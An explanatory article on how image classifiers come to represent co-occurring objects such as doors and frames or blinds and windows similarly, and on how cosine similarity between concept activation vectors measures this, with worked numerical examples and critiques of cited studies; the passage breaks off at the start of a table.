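# How image classifiers link objects that appear together, and how concept similarity scores measure it

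## What it means for a classifier to treat two objects as similar

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "bedroom" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn the picture into long lists of numbers and compute the category from those. Researchers can compare the numbers for two kinds of object, and sometimes the numbers are nearly alike even though the objects are quite different. A door and its frame could form such a pair, and so could a blind and a window.

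The two objects in each pair differ in type and purpose. A door swings within a fixed frame, and a blind blocks the light that a window lets in. But most photographs of a door also show its frame, and most photographs of a blind show the window behind it, so a network trained on them may come to represent the two objects in similar ways. An explanation of the network's output may then name the door when the network actually depends on the frame.

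### Layers, activations and concepts

A neural network computes in stages called layers. The first layer takes the pixel values, each later layer takes the output of the one before it, and the last layer produces a score for every category. The layers in between are made of units, each of which computes a number from its inputs. In a convolutional network, a long-standing design for images, the units are filters that each produce a grid of numbers, one for each region of the image.

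An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for an image or for one region of it. AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, has 256 filters in its last convolutional layer, so its activation for one region has 256 numbers. Averaging each filter's outputs across all regions gives a list of the same length for the whole image. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space called the layer's activation space.

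A concept is a human-named thing or property that a researcher looks for in that space. *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of the field by Schwalbe (2022), defines a concept as any notion that natural language can describe and that a person can attach as a label to an image or a patch of one. Concepts include objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and whole scenes. A concept need not be one of the network's categories. A network that learns only to name scenes has no output for "door", yet its inner layers may carry information about doors. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) note that units which detect objects emerge in networks trained to recognise places.

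To locate a concept, a researcher needs a probe set of labelled images with and without it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) gives a typical setup of 50 images with the object and 50 without, plus another 100 of each to check the result. The researcher passes the images through the network, records the activations at one layer, and finds a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. This direction is called the concept vector, or concept activation vector (CAV). The researcher can compute it by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's, or by fitting a simple linear classifier and taking its weights.

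Early work inspected single filters, which are simpler to inspect than directions (weighted combinations of filters). *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared the two in AlexNet. At the last convolutional layer, a weighted combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts in marking the concept's pixels, and for 88.1% in detecting whether the image contained the concept. Concepts also share filters. For example, one filter in that layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

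### The cosine between two concept vectors

With a vector for each concept, the usual concept similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. According to Schwalbe, the practice comes from language models, where the cosine between word vectors had been found to reflect how the words' meanings are related.

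Suppose a layer has only two units, so every activation is a pair of numbers. The values below are invented, and for simplicity, the average activation for images without the concept is the same for all three concepts.

| Concept | Average activation with it | Average without it | Concept vector | Cosine with "door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | (5, 6) | (2, 4) | (3, 2) | 1 |
| door frame | (4, 7) | (2, 4) | (2, 3) | 0.92 |
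| car | (4, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, −3) | 0 |

For door and door frame, the sum of products is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. Both vectors have length √13, so the cosine is 12/13, or about 0.92, an angle of roughly 23 degrees. For door and car, the sum is 6 − 6 = 0, so the cosine is also 0. For frame and car, the cosine is −5/13, or about −0.38. Doubling the length of any vector would not change these cosines, because the cosine depends only on direction.

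The same numbers can illustrate entanglement, in which the vector for one concept also responds to another. Suppose an image region shows a bare frame and has the activation (4, 7). Its displacement from the average without a door is (2, 3), and the product of that displacement with the door vector is 12. A typical door scores 13. A detector that used the door vector with a cut-off of 6.5, half the typical door's score, would report a door where there is only a frame.

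Two units or features co-activate when they are active on the same images, whatever the angle between their directions. The two units in the example have perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is zero, but both activations rise when a door is present, by 3 and by 2.

### Broden and ADE20K

Much of the work on concepts in classifiers takes its probe sets from two collections of labelled images. ADE20K consists mainly of photographs of everyday scenes, in which annotators outlined the objects and many of their parts. Zhou and colleagues compiled Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset", from ADE and four other sources, which add more objects and parts as well as materials and textures. Broden has 1,197 classes, and Fong and Vedaldi put its size at over 60,000 images.

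Most of the images are labeled pixel by pixel, and one pixel can have several labels. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a pixel that one source marks as the left front leg of a cat. In Broden, that pixel has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". They also merged labels from different sources by shared synonyms, so that each class corresponds to an English word, and dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and "top".

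An object class has 491 images on average, but the minimum for any class is 10, and small classes make poor probe sets. Fong and Vedaldi's image-level vectors failed to beat a single filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer for 133 concepts, and 103 of those concepts had at most 20 positive training examples. To avoid this problem, *Probing the Probes* keeps only the 148 objects that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1% of the image area.

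The labels are also incomplete. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) describes paying online workers to add missing labels to 1,050 randomly chosen ADE20K images before using them as tests. Missing labels do more harm than a smaller sample would. If an annotator outlined a door but skipped its frame, the image may enter the probe set as an example of "no door frame", and a count of how often the two objects appear together will be too low.

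### Five reasons for a high score

A high cosine similarity does not explain why two concepts are close. There are at least five possible reasons, and how far one should trust the network depends on the reason.

The most familiar kind of similarity is belonging to the same category. In Fong and Vedaldi's measurements on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet (1.2 million pictures in 1,000 object classes), the concept nearest to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81, followed by "horse" at 0.73. The concept nearest to "building" was "house", at 0.77. *Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) uses "semantic similarity" only for closeness in a hierarchy of kinds, such as the lexical database WordNet. The wider term "relatedness" also covers other links in meaning. By these definitions, a door and a door frame are strongly related but only weakly similar.

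Objects can also look alike. Those that do often belong to the same category, but an orchid and a sunflower, Brust and Denzler's example, are both flowers and look very different. Visual similarity is harder to define than semantic similarity. Brust and Denzler computed five measures of each for all pairs of classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The rankings of pairs from the five semantic measures largely agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 (where 1 would be the identical order), but the average for the five visual measures was only 0.17. Anyone who attributes a high cosine to visual similarity should therefore specify in what respect the two things look alike. For example, Zhou and colleagues describe a unit that human raters called a "windows" detector and that their automatic method matched to the texture "chequered". Panes in a grid do resemble a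 chequered cloth, and the unit may well respond to the pattern wherever it occurs.

A classifier can also treat a part and its whole as similar. In AlexNet, the cosine was 0.73 between "dog" and "muzzle" and 0.86 between "wheel" and "bicycle". For most concepts, Fong and Vedaldi fitted one vector to mark the concept's pixels and another to tell whether an image contains it. They suggest that the pixel-level vectors group objects of the same category, while the image-level vectors group wholes with their parts. Their lists only partly support this. The pixel-level neighbours of "wheel" are bicycle, motorbike and carriage, which all have wheels, and the image-level neighbours of "house" include "dacha" and "hovel", which are kinds of house.

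Two objects co-occur when they appear in the same image more often than chance would predict. The comparison with chance matters because some objects, such as walls, appear with nearly everything. If doors appear in 300 of 1,000 photographs and door frames in 200, chance alone would put both in about 60 of them (0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000), so a count of 190 would be about three times the chance level. A part nearly always co-occurs with its whole, so the clearest cases are objects that appear together without one being part of the other. Published examples include "wheel" and "road", which had an image-level cosine of 0.51 in AlexNet, and "house" and "path", which had 0.56. For ResNet-50, a later and deeper classifier also trained on ImageNet, *Explaining Explainability* (2024) lists bicycle, road and hedge as the concepts most similar to "sidewalk". *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) reports a related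 pattern among a classifier's own output categories. In a graph of similarities estimated from the weights of an EfficientNet model, coral reef, snorkel and jellyfish fall into one group, although one is a place, one a piece of equipment and one an animal. These cases are suggestive, but none of them isolates co-occurrence as the cause. A bicycle and a sidewalk might be close because they appear together, or because both appear in street scenes.

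The latter possibility is shared context, which means that two objects appear in the same kinds of scene, whether or not they appear together. Many rooms have either a blind or a curtain at the window, so the two may seldom appear in the same photograph, even though they appear in similar rooms. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) builds tables of counts from ADE20K and two other image collections, with a row and a column for every object and, in each cell, the number of images that contain both. Co-occurrence is the count in a single cell, and shared context is the similarity between two whole rows. Suppose blinds appear 90 times with a window, 30 with a bed, 25 with a sofa and once with a road, and curtains appear 180, 62, 48 and 2 times with the same objects. The cosine between these two invented rows is above 0.99, even if no image contains both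 a blind and a curtain.

It is less certain whether shared context alone produces a high cosine between concept vectors, because the vectors of alternative objects may also point away from each other. *Explaining Explainability* found negative cosines between mutually exclusive concepts in Elements, an artificial dataset with neatly grouped properties. Blinds and curtains appear in similar surroundings, but an image with a blind is more likely than most to lack a curtain, which works against the effect of those surroundings. The paper describes such clean groupings as unlikely in natural photographs, where concepts seldom exclude one another so strictly.

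### What the door and window pairs combine

Neither of the two opening pairs is a pure case of any one reason.

| Possible reason | Door and door frame | Blind and window |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | Weak: both are fixtures of a building | Weak: one is a covering, the other an opening |
| Visual resemblance | Upright rectangles, often in the same paint or wood | Slats and panes both form regular patterns |
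| Part and whole | Strong if "door" means the whole doorway | Arguable: a blind is an addition to the window |
| Co-occurrence | Nearly constant | A blind nearly always comes with a window |
| Shared context | Same rooms, corridors and facades | Same rooms |

Objects that appear together are harder to separate when they touch or overlap. A frame borders its door on three sides, so an image region at the edge of a door usually contains some of both. A lowered blind covers the glass, so the region that would have shown a window shows a blind instead. Cropping the picture around one object therefore rarely removes the other.

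Blinds also depend on windows much more than windows depend on blinds. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 photographs show a window and 50 show a blind, always at a window. Every photograph with a blind then has a window, but only one in eight photographs with a window has a blind. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so a high score would not show which of the two objects the network can represent without the other.

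The door and window pairs are illustrations without measured scores. *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* (d'Aquin, 2023) lays out a layer's activations on a grid and records which cells respond to each concept, but it does not cover doors or windows. Its concepts are groups of painters, in a network that reads biographies, and age, gender and ethnicity, in a network that estimates age from photographs. It also scores each concept against the whole dataset and leaves the comparison of concepts with one another to later work.

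Anyone measuring the similarity of door and door frame, or of window and blind, with Broden or ADE20K should first check the labels. Because a Broden pixel can carry several labels, the pixels of a door frame may also count as "door" if the annotators outlined the frame as part of the door, or only as "door frame" if they treated it as a separate object. In the first case, the two concept vectors are learned partly from the same pixels, so some of their similarity comes from the labelling. For window and blind, one has to find out whether "window" covers the entire fitting or just the visible glass, and whether an image still counts as containing a window when a blind hides all the glass. Merged synonyms also need checking, since a class may include objects that its sources had listed under another word. The answers determine which images go into each probe set, so a score for either pair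 is hard to interpret without them.

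## Why training links objects that appear together

Even with perfect labels, a network might represent a blind and a window in similar ways because of how it learned. In training, the network scores the possible labels for a picture, and a formula called the loss measures how far those scores are from the correct label. The training program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure favours anything in the picture that predicts the label, whether it is the object itself or something that usually appears with it.

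### One object as evidence for another

Suppose that windows appear in 30% of a set of photographs, and that blinds appear in 30% of the photographs with a window and 1% of those without. (The 1% might be blinds over glass doors.) In 1,000 photographs, the counts would be:

| | Blind | No blind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| No window | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| Total | 97 | 903 | 1,000 |

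A blind raises the probability of a window from 0.30 to 90/97, or about 0.93. The absence of a blind lowers it only to 210/903, or about 0.23. A window also raises the probability of a blind, from 0.097 to 0.30. Each object makes the other about 3.1 times as likely, although most windows have no blind.

A network trained to detect windows would therefore find more of them if it responded to slats, especially in photographs where glare or the blind itself hides the glass. Responding to slats would rarely make it detect a window where there is none, because only 7 photographs in 1,000 show a blind without a window.

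A scene classifier has no "window" label, so it has to learn the link between windows and blinds from the scene labels. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 photographs show bedrooms, 160 of those have a window, and blinds are no more common at bedroom windows than at others. A window then raises the probability of "bedroom" from 0.20 to 0.53, and a blind raises it to about 0.50, so training will push the network to count both as evidence for "bedroom". When a window is certain to be present, the blind adds nothing under these assumptions, since the probability is 0.53 with or without it. The blind helps when the window is hard to make out.

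### How shared evidence reaches the activations

In the last layer of a typical classifier, the score for "bedroom" is a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer. For a single photograph, a training step changes each weight by the step size times the error times the activation of the unit that feeds it. If the network gives a bedroom photograph a probability of 0.2 for "bedroom", the error is 0.8. Suppose the step size is 0.1, and one unit that responds to windows and another that responds to blinds both have an activation of 1. Their weights each increase by 0.08, while the weight of a unit with an activation of 0 doesn't change. Over many photographs, units that are active on the same images tend to acquire similar weights, and the corrections passed back through those weights to earlier layers become similar too.

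However, a window unit and a blind unit with identical weights for "bedroom" are still perpendicular, like the two units in the door example. Equal weights do not make two directions similar, but other features of the design can bring the representations closer.

A unit's receptive field is the area of the picture that can affect it. This area grows with depth, because each layer combines neighbouring outputs of the layer before. For example, a network might use 3 × 3 filters and halve the resolution after filtering in each of its first three layers. A unit's receptive field would then be 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 8 in the second, 18 in the third and 70 in the sixth. A sixth-layer unit centred on the slats of a blind may also cover the window frame and some of the wall. If training strengthens that unit's response to bedrooms, it can do so by strengthening its response to the slats,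 the frame or both.

Many classifiers pool each filter's outputs just before the last layer, averaging them over the whole image and discarding their locations. With a 7 × 7 grid of regions, each region supplies one forty-ninth of the average and, during training, receives one forty-ninth of the correction, whatever it contains. In a bedroom photograph, the regions with the blind, the window and the bed all receive the same push towards a higher "bedroom" score. Pooling can also affect objects that only share a context. A blind in one bedroom and a curtain in another receive pushes in similar directions, even if no photograph contains both.

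The labels can also prevent a network from linking objects. If the categories included "room with blinds" and "room with curtains", a network that treated blinds and curtains alike would make mistakes, and training would correct them. A scene classifier can ignore the difference without losing accuracy if none of its categories depend on it. Two networks trained on the same photographs could therefore link different objects if their label sets differed.

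### Why the two may stay at right angles

A network with enough dimensions can use the association between two objects without merging their representations. For example, it can give windows and blinds perpendicular directions, each with a positive weight for "bedroom". Both directions activate in photographs that show both objects, even though their cosine similarity is 0. Keeping the directions separate also prevents a bare window from registering as a blind.

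Looking at single units would not show which arrangement a network has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which two features are each stored in their own unit, and the code is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both units now respond to both features, but the features' directions are still perpendicular, and rotating the code back restores the original exactly.

How much room a network has is the subject of the theory of superposition, which concerns networks that represent more features than a layer has dimensions. (A feature here is any property that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it.) Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so five features stored there must overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define features as being in superposition when each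 one's direction overlaps with at least one other and a decoder can still recover all their values with little error. In their model, the value read out for feature i is

readout(i) = |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

where fᵢ is the true value of the feature, wᵢ is its direction, bᵢ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other features. A final step replaces negative results with zero. The sum is called interference, because it lets other features alter the readout.

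Interference between unrelated features is noise, and in the usual account of superposition, a network keeps it small or makes it negative so that the final step removes it. Prieto and colleagues argue that interference between correlated features can help. Suppose that a door and its frame share one direction and that each vector has a squared length of 0.5. When both objects are present, each readout is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct. When only the frame is present, both readouts are 0.5, so the frame's is too low and the door's is too high. If bare frames are rare, this adds little to the average error, and sharing a direction saves a dimension.

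To see when networks learn such an arrangement, Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. The input had 12 synthetic features whose correlations formed a ring, and the researchers varied the number of units in the compressed layer. With fewer than 6 units, the features' directions formed a ring that followed the correlations. With 6 to 10 units, the features formed pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. With 12 units, each feature's direction was perpendicular to all the others, and the weights no longer reflected the correlations.

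Even when a model has enough room to represent features in perpendicular directions, it may not do so, because training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues point out that perpendicular directions incur a larger penalty. Keeping d features separate at full strength requires weights with a total squared length of about d, while projecting them onto m shared dimensions requires only m.

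The penalty alone can produce a high cosine, even in a linear autoencoder that has two units and so has room for both of its features, "door" and "frame". Suppose each feature is present in half of the images, and the two disagree in 5% of them. The layer can be thought of as storing the features' sum and difference, each divided by √2, with variances of 0.475 and 0.025. If the penalty is λ times the total squared length of the vectors, the best solution keeps a share 1 − λ/(2s) of a component with variance s, or none of it if that number is negative. The cosine between the door and frame vectors is the first share minus the second, divided by their total.

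| Penalty λ | Share of the sum kept | Share of the difference kept | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |

The difference between door and frame rarely matters for reconstruction, so the penalty removes it first. If the two features were uncorrelated, both shares would shrink equally and the cosine would stay at 0 until both were gone.

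### Results from language and from an unlabelled vision model

Prieto and colleagues ran their main experiments on text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia articles, and trained autoencoders to reconstruct those lists. With 200 units, the word vectors clustered by meaning, such as sports or proper names. With 800 units, the clusters weakened, but they returned when training included weight decay.

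The interference helps the autoencoder reconstruct individual words. The vectors for the months form a circle in calendar order, and the vector for "Christmas" lies near the one for "December", so the presence of "December" in a passage contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The reconstruction of "Beatles" depends mostly on the surrounding words. The autoencoder reconstructs it poorly when it is the only input, but the other words improve the result in 81% of the validation passages that contain "Beatles". As the layer grows, the vectors for the months become nearly perpendicular while those for the Roman numerals still overlap, so a single network may use nearly perpendicular vectors for one pair of correlated features and overlapping vectors for another.

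A more direct derivation comes from Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, who also study language. They start from a measure of how far two words exceed chance:

M = (P(both) − P(first) P(second)) / ½(P(both) + P(first) P(second))

M is 0 for words that co-occur at the chance rate, −2 for words that never co-occur, and close to 2 for words that appear together far more often than chance. In the invented example of blinds and windows above, it would be about 1.02. Word2vec, an early method that turns words into vectors, learns vectors that can be computed approximately from a table of these values. Nava and Wyart found that M falls roughly exponentially with the distance between two words in WordNet. They proved that if M depends only on that distance and falls as it grows, the first main directions of the vectors separate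 the broadest groups in a family tree of words, such as plants and animals, and later ones separate finer groups, such as birds and fish. They found this pattern in word2vec and in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google.

Neither result transfers directly to image classifiers. Word2vec learns to predict which words appear near one another, so it models co-occurrence directly, while a classifier learns about co-occurring objects only as far as they help it predict the label. An autoencoder that merges two features makes a reconstruction error whenever they differ, but merging them increases a scene classifier's error only if the label depends on the difference. A classifier may therefore merge objects that an autoencoder of the same size would keep separate.

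Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Into the Rabbit Hull*) extracted 32,000 concept directions from a 768-dimensional layer of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. With so many directions in that space, most had to overlap at least slightly, but the overlaps were larger and more clustered than in an arrangement that keeps directions as far apart as possible. The 100 concepts most important for a given task, such as estimating depth, were also more closely aligned with one another than randomly chosen concepts. Co-occurrence may not explain this alignment, because concepts useful for the same task may be alike in other ways, and the study did not vary how often they appeared together. The method also builds each direction as a mixture of real activations, which could add some alignment.

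### Red and triangle in the Elements dataset

*Explaining Explainability* comes closer to a test, because it varies an association between two concepts and trains a classifier on each version. Its Elements dataset contains computer-generated images, each 256 pixels wide with four objects. In the simple version, an object is red, green or blue, has one of four shapes (square, circle, triangle or plus), and is solid, spotted or striped. The network has 69 classes and must name every combination of two or three properties in the image, such as "striped squares" or "spotted blue triangles". An accurate network therefore has to represent each property in a usable form.

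The networks had six convolutional layers with 64 filters each, followed by average pooling and a final scoring layer. The study trained one on each of three datasets, which differed in how red and triangle were associated. For each concept it then fitted 30 vectors, using the same positive images but a different random set of negatives each time, and averaged the cosines between vectors with different negatives. It presents the averages as a colour-coded grid and describes the results in words:

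| Training set | Rule | Similarity of "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|---|
| First | All combinations equally likely | No positive association |
| Second | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have any colour | Small and positive |
| Third | All red objects are triangles, and all triangles are red | Close to the similarity of a concept with itself |

The study attributes the trend to the growing association between the two concepts. A shortage of dimensions is an unlikely cause, since the simple version has only ten properties and the study notes that its networks have more neurons than features. The labels plausibly explain the trend. In the second dataset, "blue triangles" is still a class, so the network needs a way to detect a triangle that is not red. In the third, "striped red" objects and "striped triangles" are the same objects, and nothing in the pictures or labels trains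 the network to tell the two properties apart.

However, the probe images changed along with the training images. The positive images for "red" contain four red objects, with shapes and textures that occur in the dataset, and the negatives are random images from the dataset. So in the second dataset, every object in the "red" images must be a triangle. In the third, the positive images for both "red" and "triangle" contain only red triangles. Any network, even one with random weights, would give these two sets nearly identical vectors.

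The effect is easy to calculate for an imaginary network that never changes. One unit's output is the share of objects that are red and another's is the share that are triangles, so the two properties have perpendicular directions. We assume that every permitted pairing of colour and shape is equally likely. Each concept vector is the average output for images that contain the concept minus the average for random images. The pairs below give the share of red objects, then the share of triangles.

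| Dataset | Random images | "Red" images | "Triangle" images | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1/3, 1/4) | (1, 1/4) | (1/3, 1) | 0 |
| Second | (1/9, 1/3) | (1, 1) | (1/3, 1) | 0.82 |
| Third | (1/7, 1/7) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The cosine rises from 0 to 1 even though the network has learned nothing. The calculation does not reproduce the study's figures, because the measured association in the second dataset was small and the study fitted linear classifiers instead of subtracting averages. But the probe images alone can produce the same rising order, so the experiment cannot show how much of the rise came from training.

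A second check in the study has the same weakness. The study multiplied the activations of new test images by the concept vectors. In the first dataset, the triangle vector gave images of red objects about the same scores as random images. In the other two datasets, it gave the red images higher scores. But the test images in those two datasets also followed their dataset's rules, so the red images contained only triangles, and even a pure triangle detector would have scored them higher. The study also showed that the linked vectors produce misleading TCAV scores (the share of a class's images for which a small step along a concept vector raises the class's score).

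The label sets also changed, because the forbidden combinations could no longer be classes. By the stated rules, the second dataset has 57 classes and the third has 49. A cleaner experiment would measure all three networks, plus an untrained one, on the same probe set, which would include red squares and blue triangles. Any difference between the trained networks would then come from their training, but it would still be unclear how much was due to the pictures and how much to the labels. The second and third networks might also produce erratic activations for combinations absent from their training data.

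The same problem affects the negative cosines that the study found between mutually exclusive concepts, such as red and blue. The study explains them by proposing that the network has learned that a red object cannot be blue or green, so its vector for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green". But the cosines would be negative even if the network stored the three colours as perpendicular vectors of equal length. The positive images for "red" contain no blue or green objects, while the random images contain many, so subtracting the random images' average from the positive images' average gives a vector that points away from blue and green.

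For k equally common colours stored this way, the cosine between any two of the vectors is −1/(k − 1). That is −0.5 for the three colours of the simple version and −0.2 for the six of the standard version. The study found weaker negative cosines in the standard version and reported that the average cosine within each group of exclusive concepts roughly followed the group's size. This pattern fits the subtraction at least as well as it fits a rule the network has learned. The same subtraction could push the vectors for "blind" and "curtain" apart, even if the network doesn't treat them as alternatives.

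## How to measure the similarity of two objects inside a network

A researcher studying a classifier trained on ordinary photographs has to estimate the links between concepts from concept vectors, because nobody chose those links in advance, as the designers of the Elements dataset did. The usual procedure is to choose labelled images and a layer, then fit a vector for each object several times, with different negative images each time. The researcher averages the cosines between the two objects' vectors and compares the result with the average for vectors fitted to random labels. Every step involves a choice, and some of the choices change the score a great deal.

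### Image labels or pixel masks

Researchers can fit an object's vector using labels for whole images or for individual pixels. Fong and Vedaldi did both. For the image-level vector, they averaged each filter's output over the image and fitted a linear classifier to separate images with the object from images without it. For the pixel-level vector, they first set each filter's output in each region to 1 if it was among that filter's highest 0.5% and to 0 otherwise. They then fitted one weight per filter so that the weighted sum of these values marked the object's pixels.

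In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the two kinds of vector gave different neighbours:

| Concept | Nearest by pixel-level vectors | Nearest by image-level vectors |
|---|---|---|
| dog | cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73, ear 0.72, tail 0.72 | muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52, nose 0.47, torso 0.44 |
| wheel | bicycle 0.86, motorbike 0.66, carriage 0.54 | headlight 0.66, car 0.53, bicycle 0.52 |
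| bedroom | (no pixel labels) | headboard 0.90, bed 0.85, pillow 0.84 |

The nearest pixel-level neighbours of "dog" are other animals, while the image-level neighbours are all parts of a dog. Within the same layer of the same network, the cosine similarity between "wheel" and "bicycle" is 0.86 with one kind of vector and 0.52 with the other.

The negatives probably explain part of the difference. Fong and Vedaldi fitted each pixel-level vector only on images that contain the object, so the negatives for "dog" were things like the grass or sofa around a dog. Such a vector rarely has to separate a dog from a cat, so features common to furry animals are enough. The dog's muzzle, ears and tail also lie inside its outline, which may be why they score almost as high as the other animals. An image-level vector has to separate pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, but it can use anything that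 often appears with a dog, including the background.

Image-level labels are therefore more sensitive to co-occurrence and cheaper to collect. Pixel masks are better for testing whether the network represents the objects themselves similarly, but they work poorly for thin or small objects. If a layer divides a 224-pixel picture into a 7 × 7 grid, each region is 32 pixels wide, and a door frame 10 pixels wide never fills one. Fong and Vedaldi attribute GoogLeNet's weaker results to its 7 × 7 grid, compared with 14 × 14 for VGG16, and they found the fitting unstable for objects that cover less than 1% of the image on average.

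The default negatives for image-level vectors are random images, which can fail when the concept is a fine detail. *Explaining Explainability* fitted vectors for clinical features of skin lesions. With random negatives, the vectors classified only 50–65% of test images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Negatives that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised this to 60–75%. For doors, the negatives could instead be rooms and facades without doors. A vector fitted against those cannot separate door images from the negatives just by detecting buildings, so the similarity score for door and frame will reflect less of their shared context. However, using the same negatives for two concepts can itself make their vectors more similar.

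### Which layers to use

Later layers usually suit whole objects better than early ones, which mostly respond to edges and colours. *Explaining Explainability* tests each concept vector on held-out images and focuses on layers where accuracy is at least 90%. In the Elements dataset, colours were easy to classify in every layer, but shapes and textures were harder in an early one, so the study left that layer out. It also skipped the last convolutional layer, but only because TCAV scores require a gradient that varies from image to image. Cosine similarity doesn't use gradients, so a similarity study can keep that layer.

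A concept's vectors in two layers can both be accurate without being equivalent. The study proves that adding a vector in one layer can have the same effect on every input as adding another vector in a later layer only if the computation between them is linear, apart from a component that repeats periodically. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, does not meet this condition. The researchers also used direct optimisation to search for matching "striped" vectors in two layers of a ResNet-50, but some mismatch always remained. A high cosine in one layer therefore does not guarantee a high cosine in the next, so a researcher should report every layer tested, not just the one with the highest score.

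The researcher also has to decide whether to average over positions. A layer with 2,048 filters and a 7 × 7 grid gives 2,048 numbers per image with averaging and 100,352 without it. The longer list records where things are in the image. When *Explaining Explainability* used positive images with stripes only at the edges, the resulting vector had most of its weight in the edge regions. If doors are mostly at the side of the picture and lamps at the top, the difference in position could lower the cosine between their vectors. Averaging removes this effect, and flipping the probe images at random reduces it.

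### How to fit the vectors

Subtracting averages and fitting a linear classifier can give opposite results. Suppose a layer has two units. The first unit's output rises by 1 for a door and by 1 for a lamp, and the second unit's output rises by 1 for a lamp only. Doors and lamps each appear in half of the images, independently of each other.

| Method | Door vector | Lamp vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
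| Subtracting averages | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| Linear classifier with the widest margin | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | −0.71 |

Subtraction finds how the activations change when the object is present. The classifier finds the weights that best isolate the object, so it uses the second unit to cancel the lamp's effect on the first. Subtraction measures more directly how similarly the network represents two objects, but it also picks up everything else that differs between the positive and negative images. The classifier is better at ignoring those differences, but it can hide a real overlap in the network. When the two methods disagree about a pair, researchers should report both scores.

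### Averaging the cosines and reading the matrix

A single vector depends on which negatives happened to be in its probe set. To reduce this dependence, the researcher fits R vectors per object (30 in *Explaining Explainability*), each with its own random negatives, and averages over all pairs with different negatives:

S(door, frame) = average of cos(door vector r, frame vector s), for all r ≠ s

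With R = 30, there are 870 such cosines, but they are far from independent, because each vector appears in 29 of them and the positive images never change. Their spread measures only the effect of changing the negative images. To measure the effect of the choice of door pictures, one has to resample the positive images too.

The same formula applied to one object gives its self-similarity, which forms the diagonal of the matrix. In an invented example:

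| | door | door frame | wall | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| door frame | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| wall | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| car | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

The diagonal is the place to start because it gives each object's self-similarity, the average cosine between its own vectors when they are computed with different negatives. For door this is only 0.80, so 0.60 between door and frame is higher than it looks. If the variation in the vectors is independent noise, dividing by the square root of the product of the two self-similarities (0.80 for door and 0.70 for frame) corrects for it: 0.60/√(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.80. The same correction raises the similarity between door and wall from 0.35 to 0.62. Wall's self-similarity is only 0.40, though, so it is better to collect more images of walls before drawing any conclusion.

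The next comparison is with vectors fitted to random labels, where both the positives and the negatives are random images. If directions were spread evenly over a space with d dimensions, the cosine between two of them would typically be within about 1/√d of zero, or 0.06 for AlexNet's 256 filters. Real activations are not spread evenly, so random labels can produce larger cosines, and measuring the range is safer than calculating it. *Explaining Explainability* uses a t-test with a threshold of p < 0.01 to compare TCAV scores from real and random vectors. The same test can be run on cosines, but treating all 870 cosines as independent will overstate the certainty.

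The number of comparisons also matters, because the highest of many similarity scores can be well above zero by chance. Fong and Vedaldi added the pixel-level vectors for "grass" and "blue", subtracted "green", and found that the nearest concept was "sky", with a similarity of 0.17. Among some 680 evenly spread random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest to any given vector would have a cosine of about 0.20, so 0.17 is unremarkable. The better evidence is that the nearest concept was the one expected from the analogy.

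Almost any two pieces of furniture might score higher than random labels, so a stricter test is to rank the pair among all the pairs in the matrix. With 100 objects there are 4,950 pairs, and a researcher can report, for example, that door and frame are in the top 1%.

Two directions with a strongly negative cosine can represent closely related concepts. Among the 32,000 directions that Fel and colleagues extracted from DINOv2, some pairs point in nearly opposite directions and represent opposite properties, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. A search for high cosines would miss these pairs. The earlier explanation for negative cosines in Elements does not apply to them, because Fel and colleagues did not obtain these directions by subtracting random images.

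### Response, mask overlap and co-activation

Three other scores are sometimes used in place of the cosine, and they measure different things. The examples for them use an invented set of 10,000 photographs:

| | Frame | No frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
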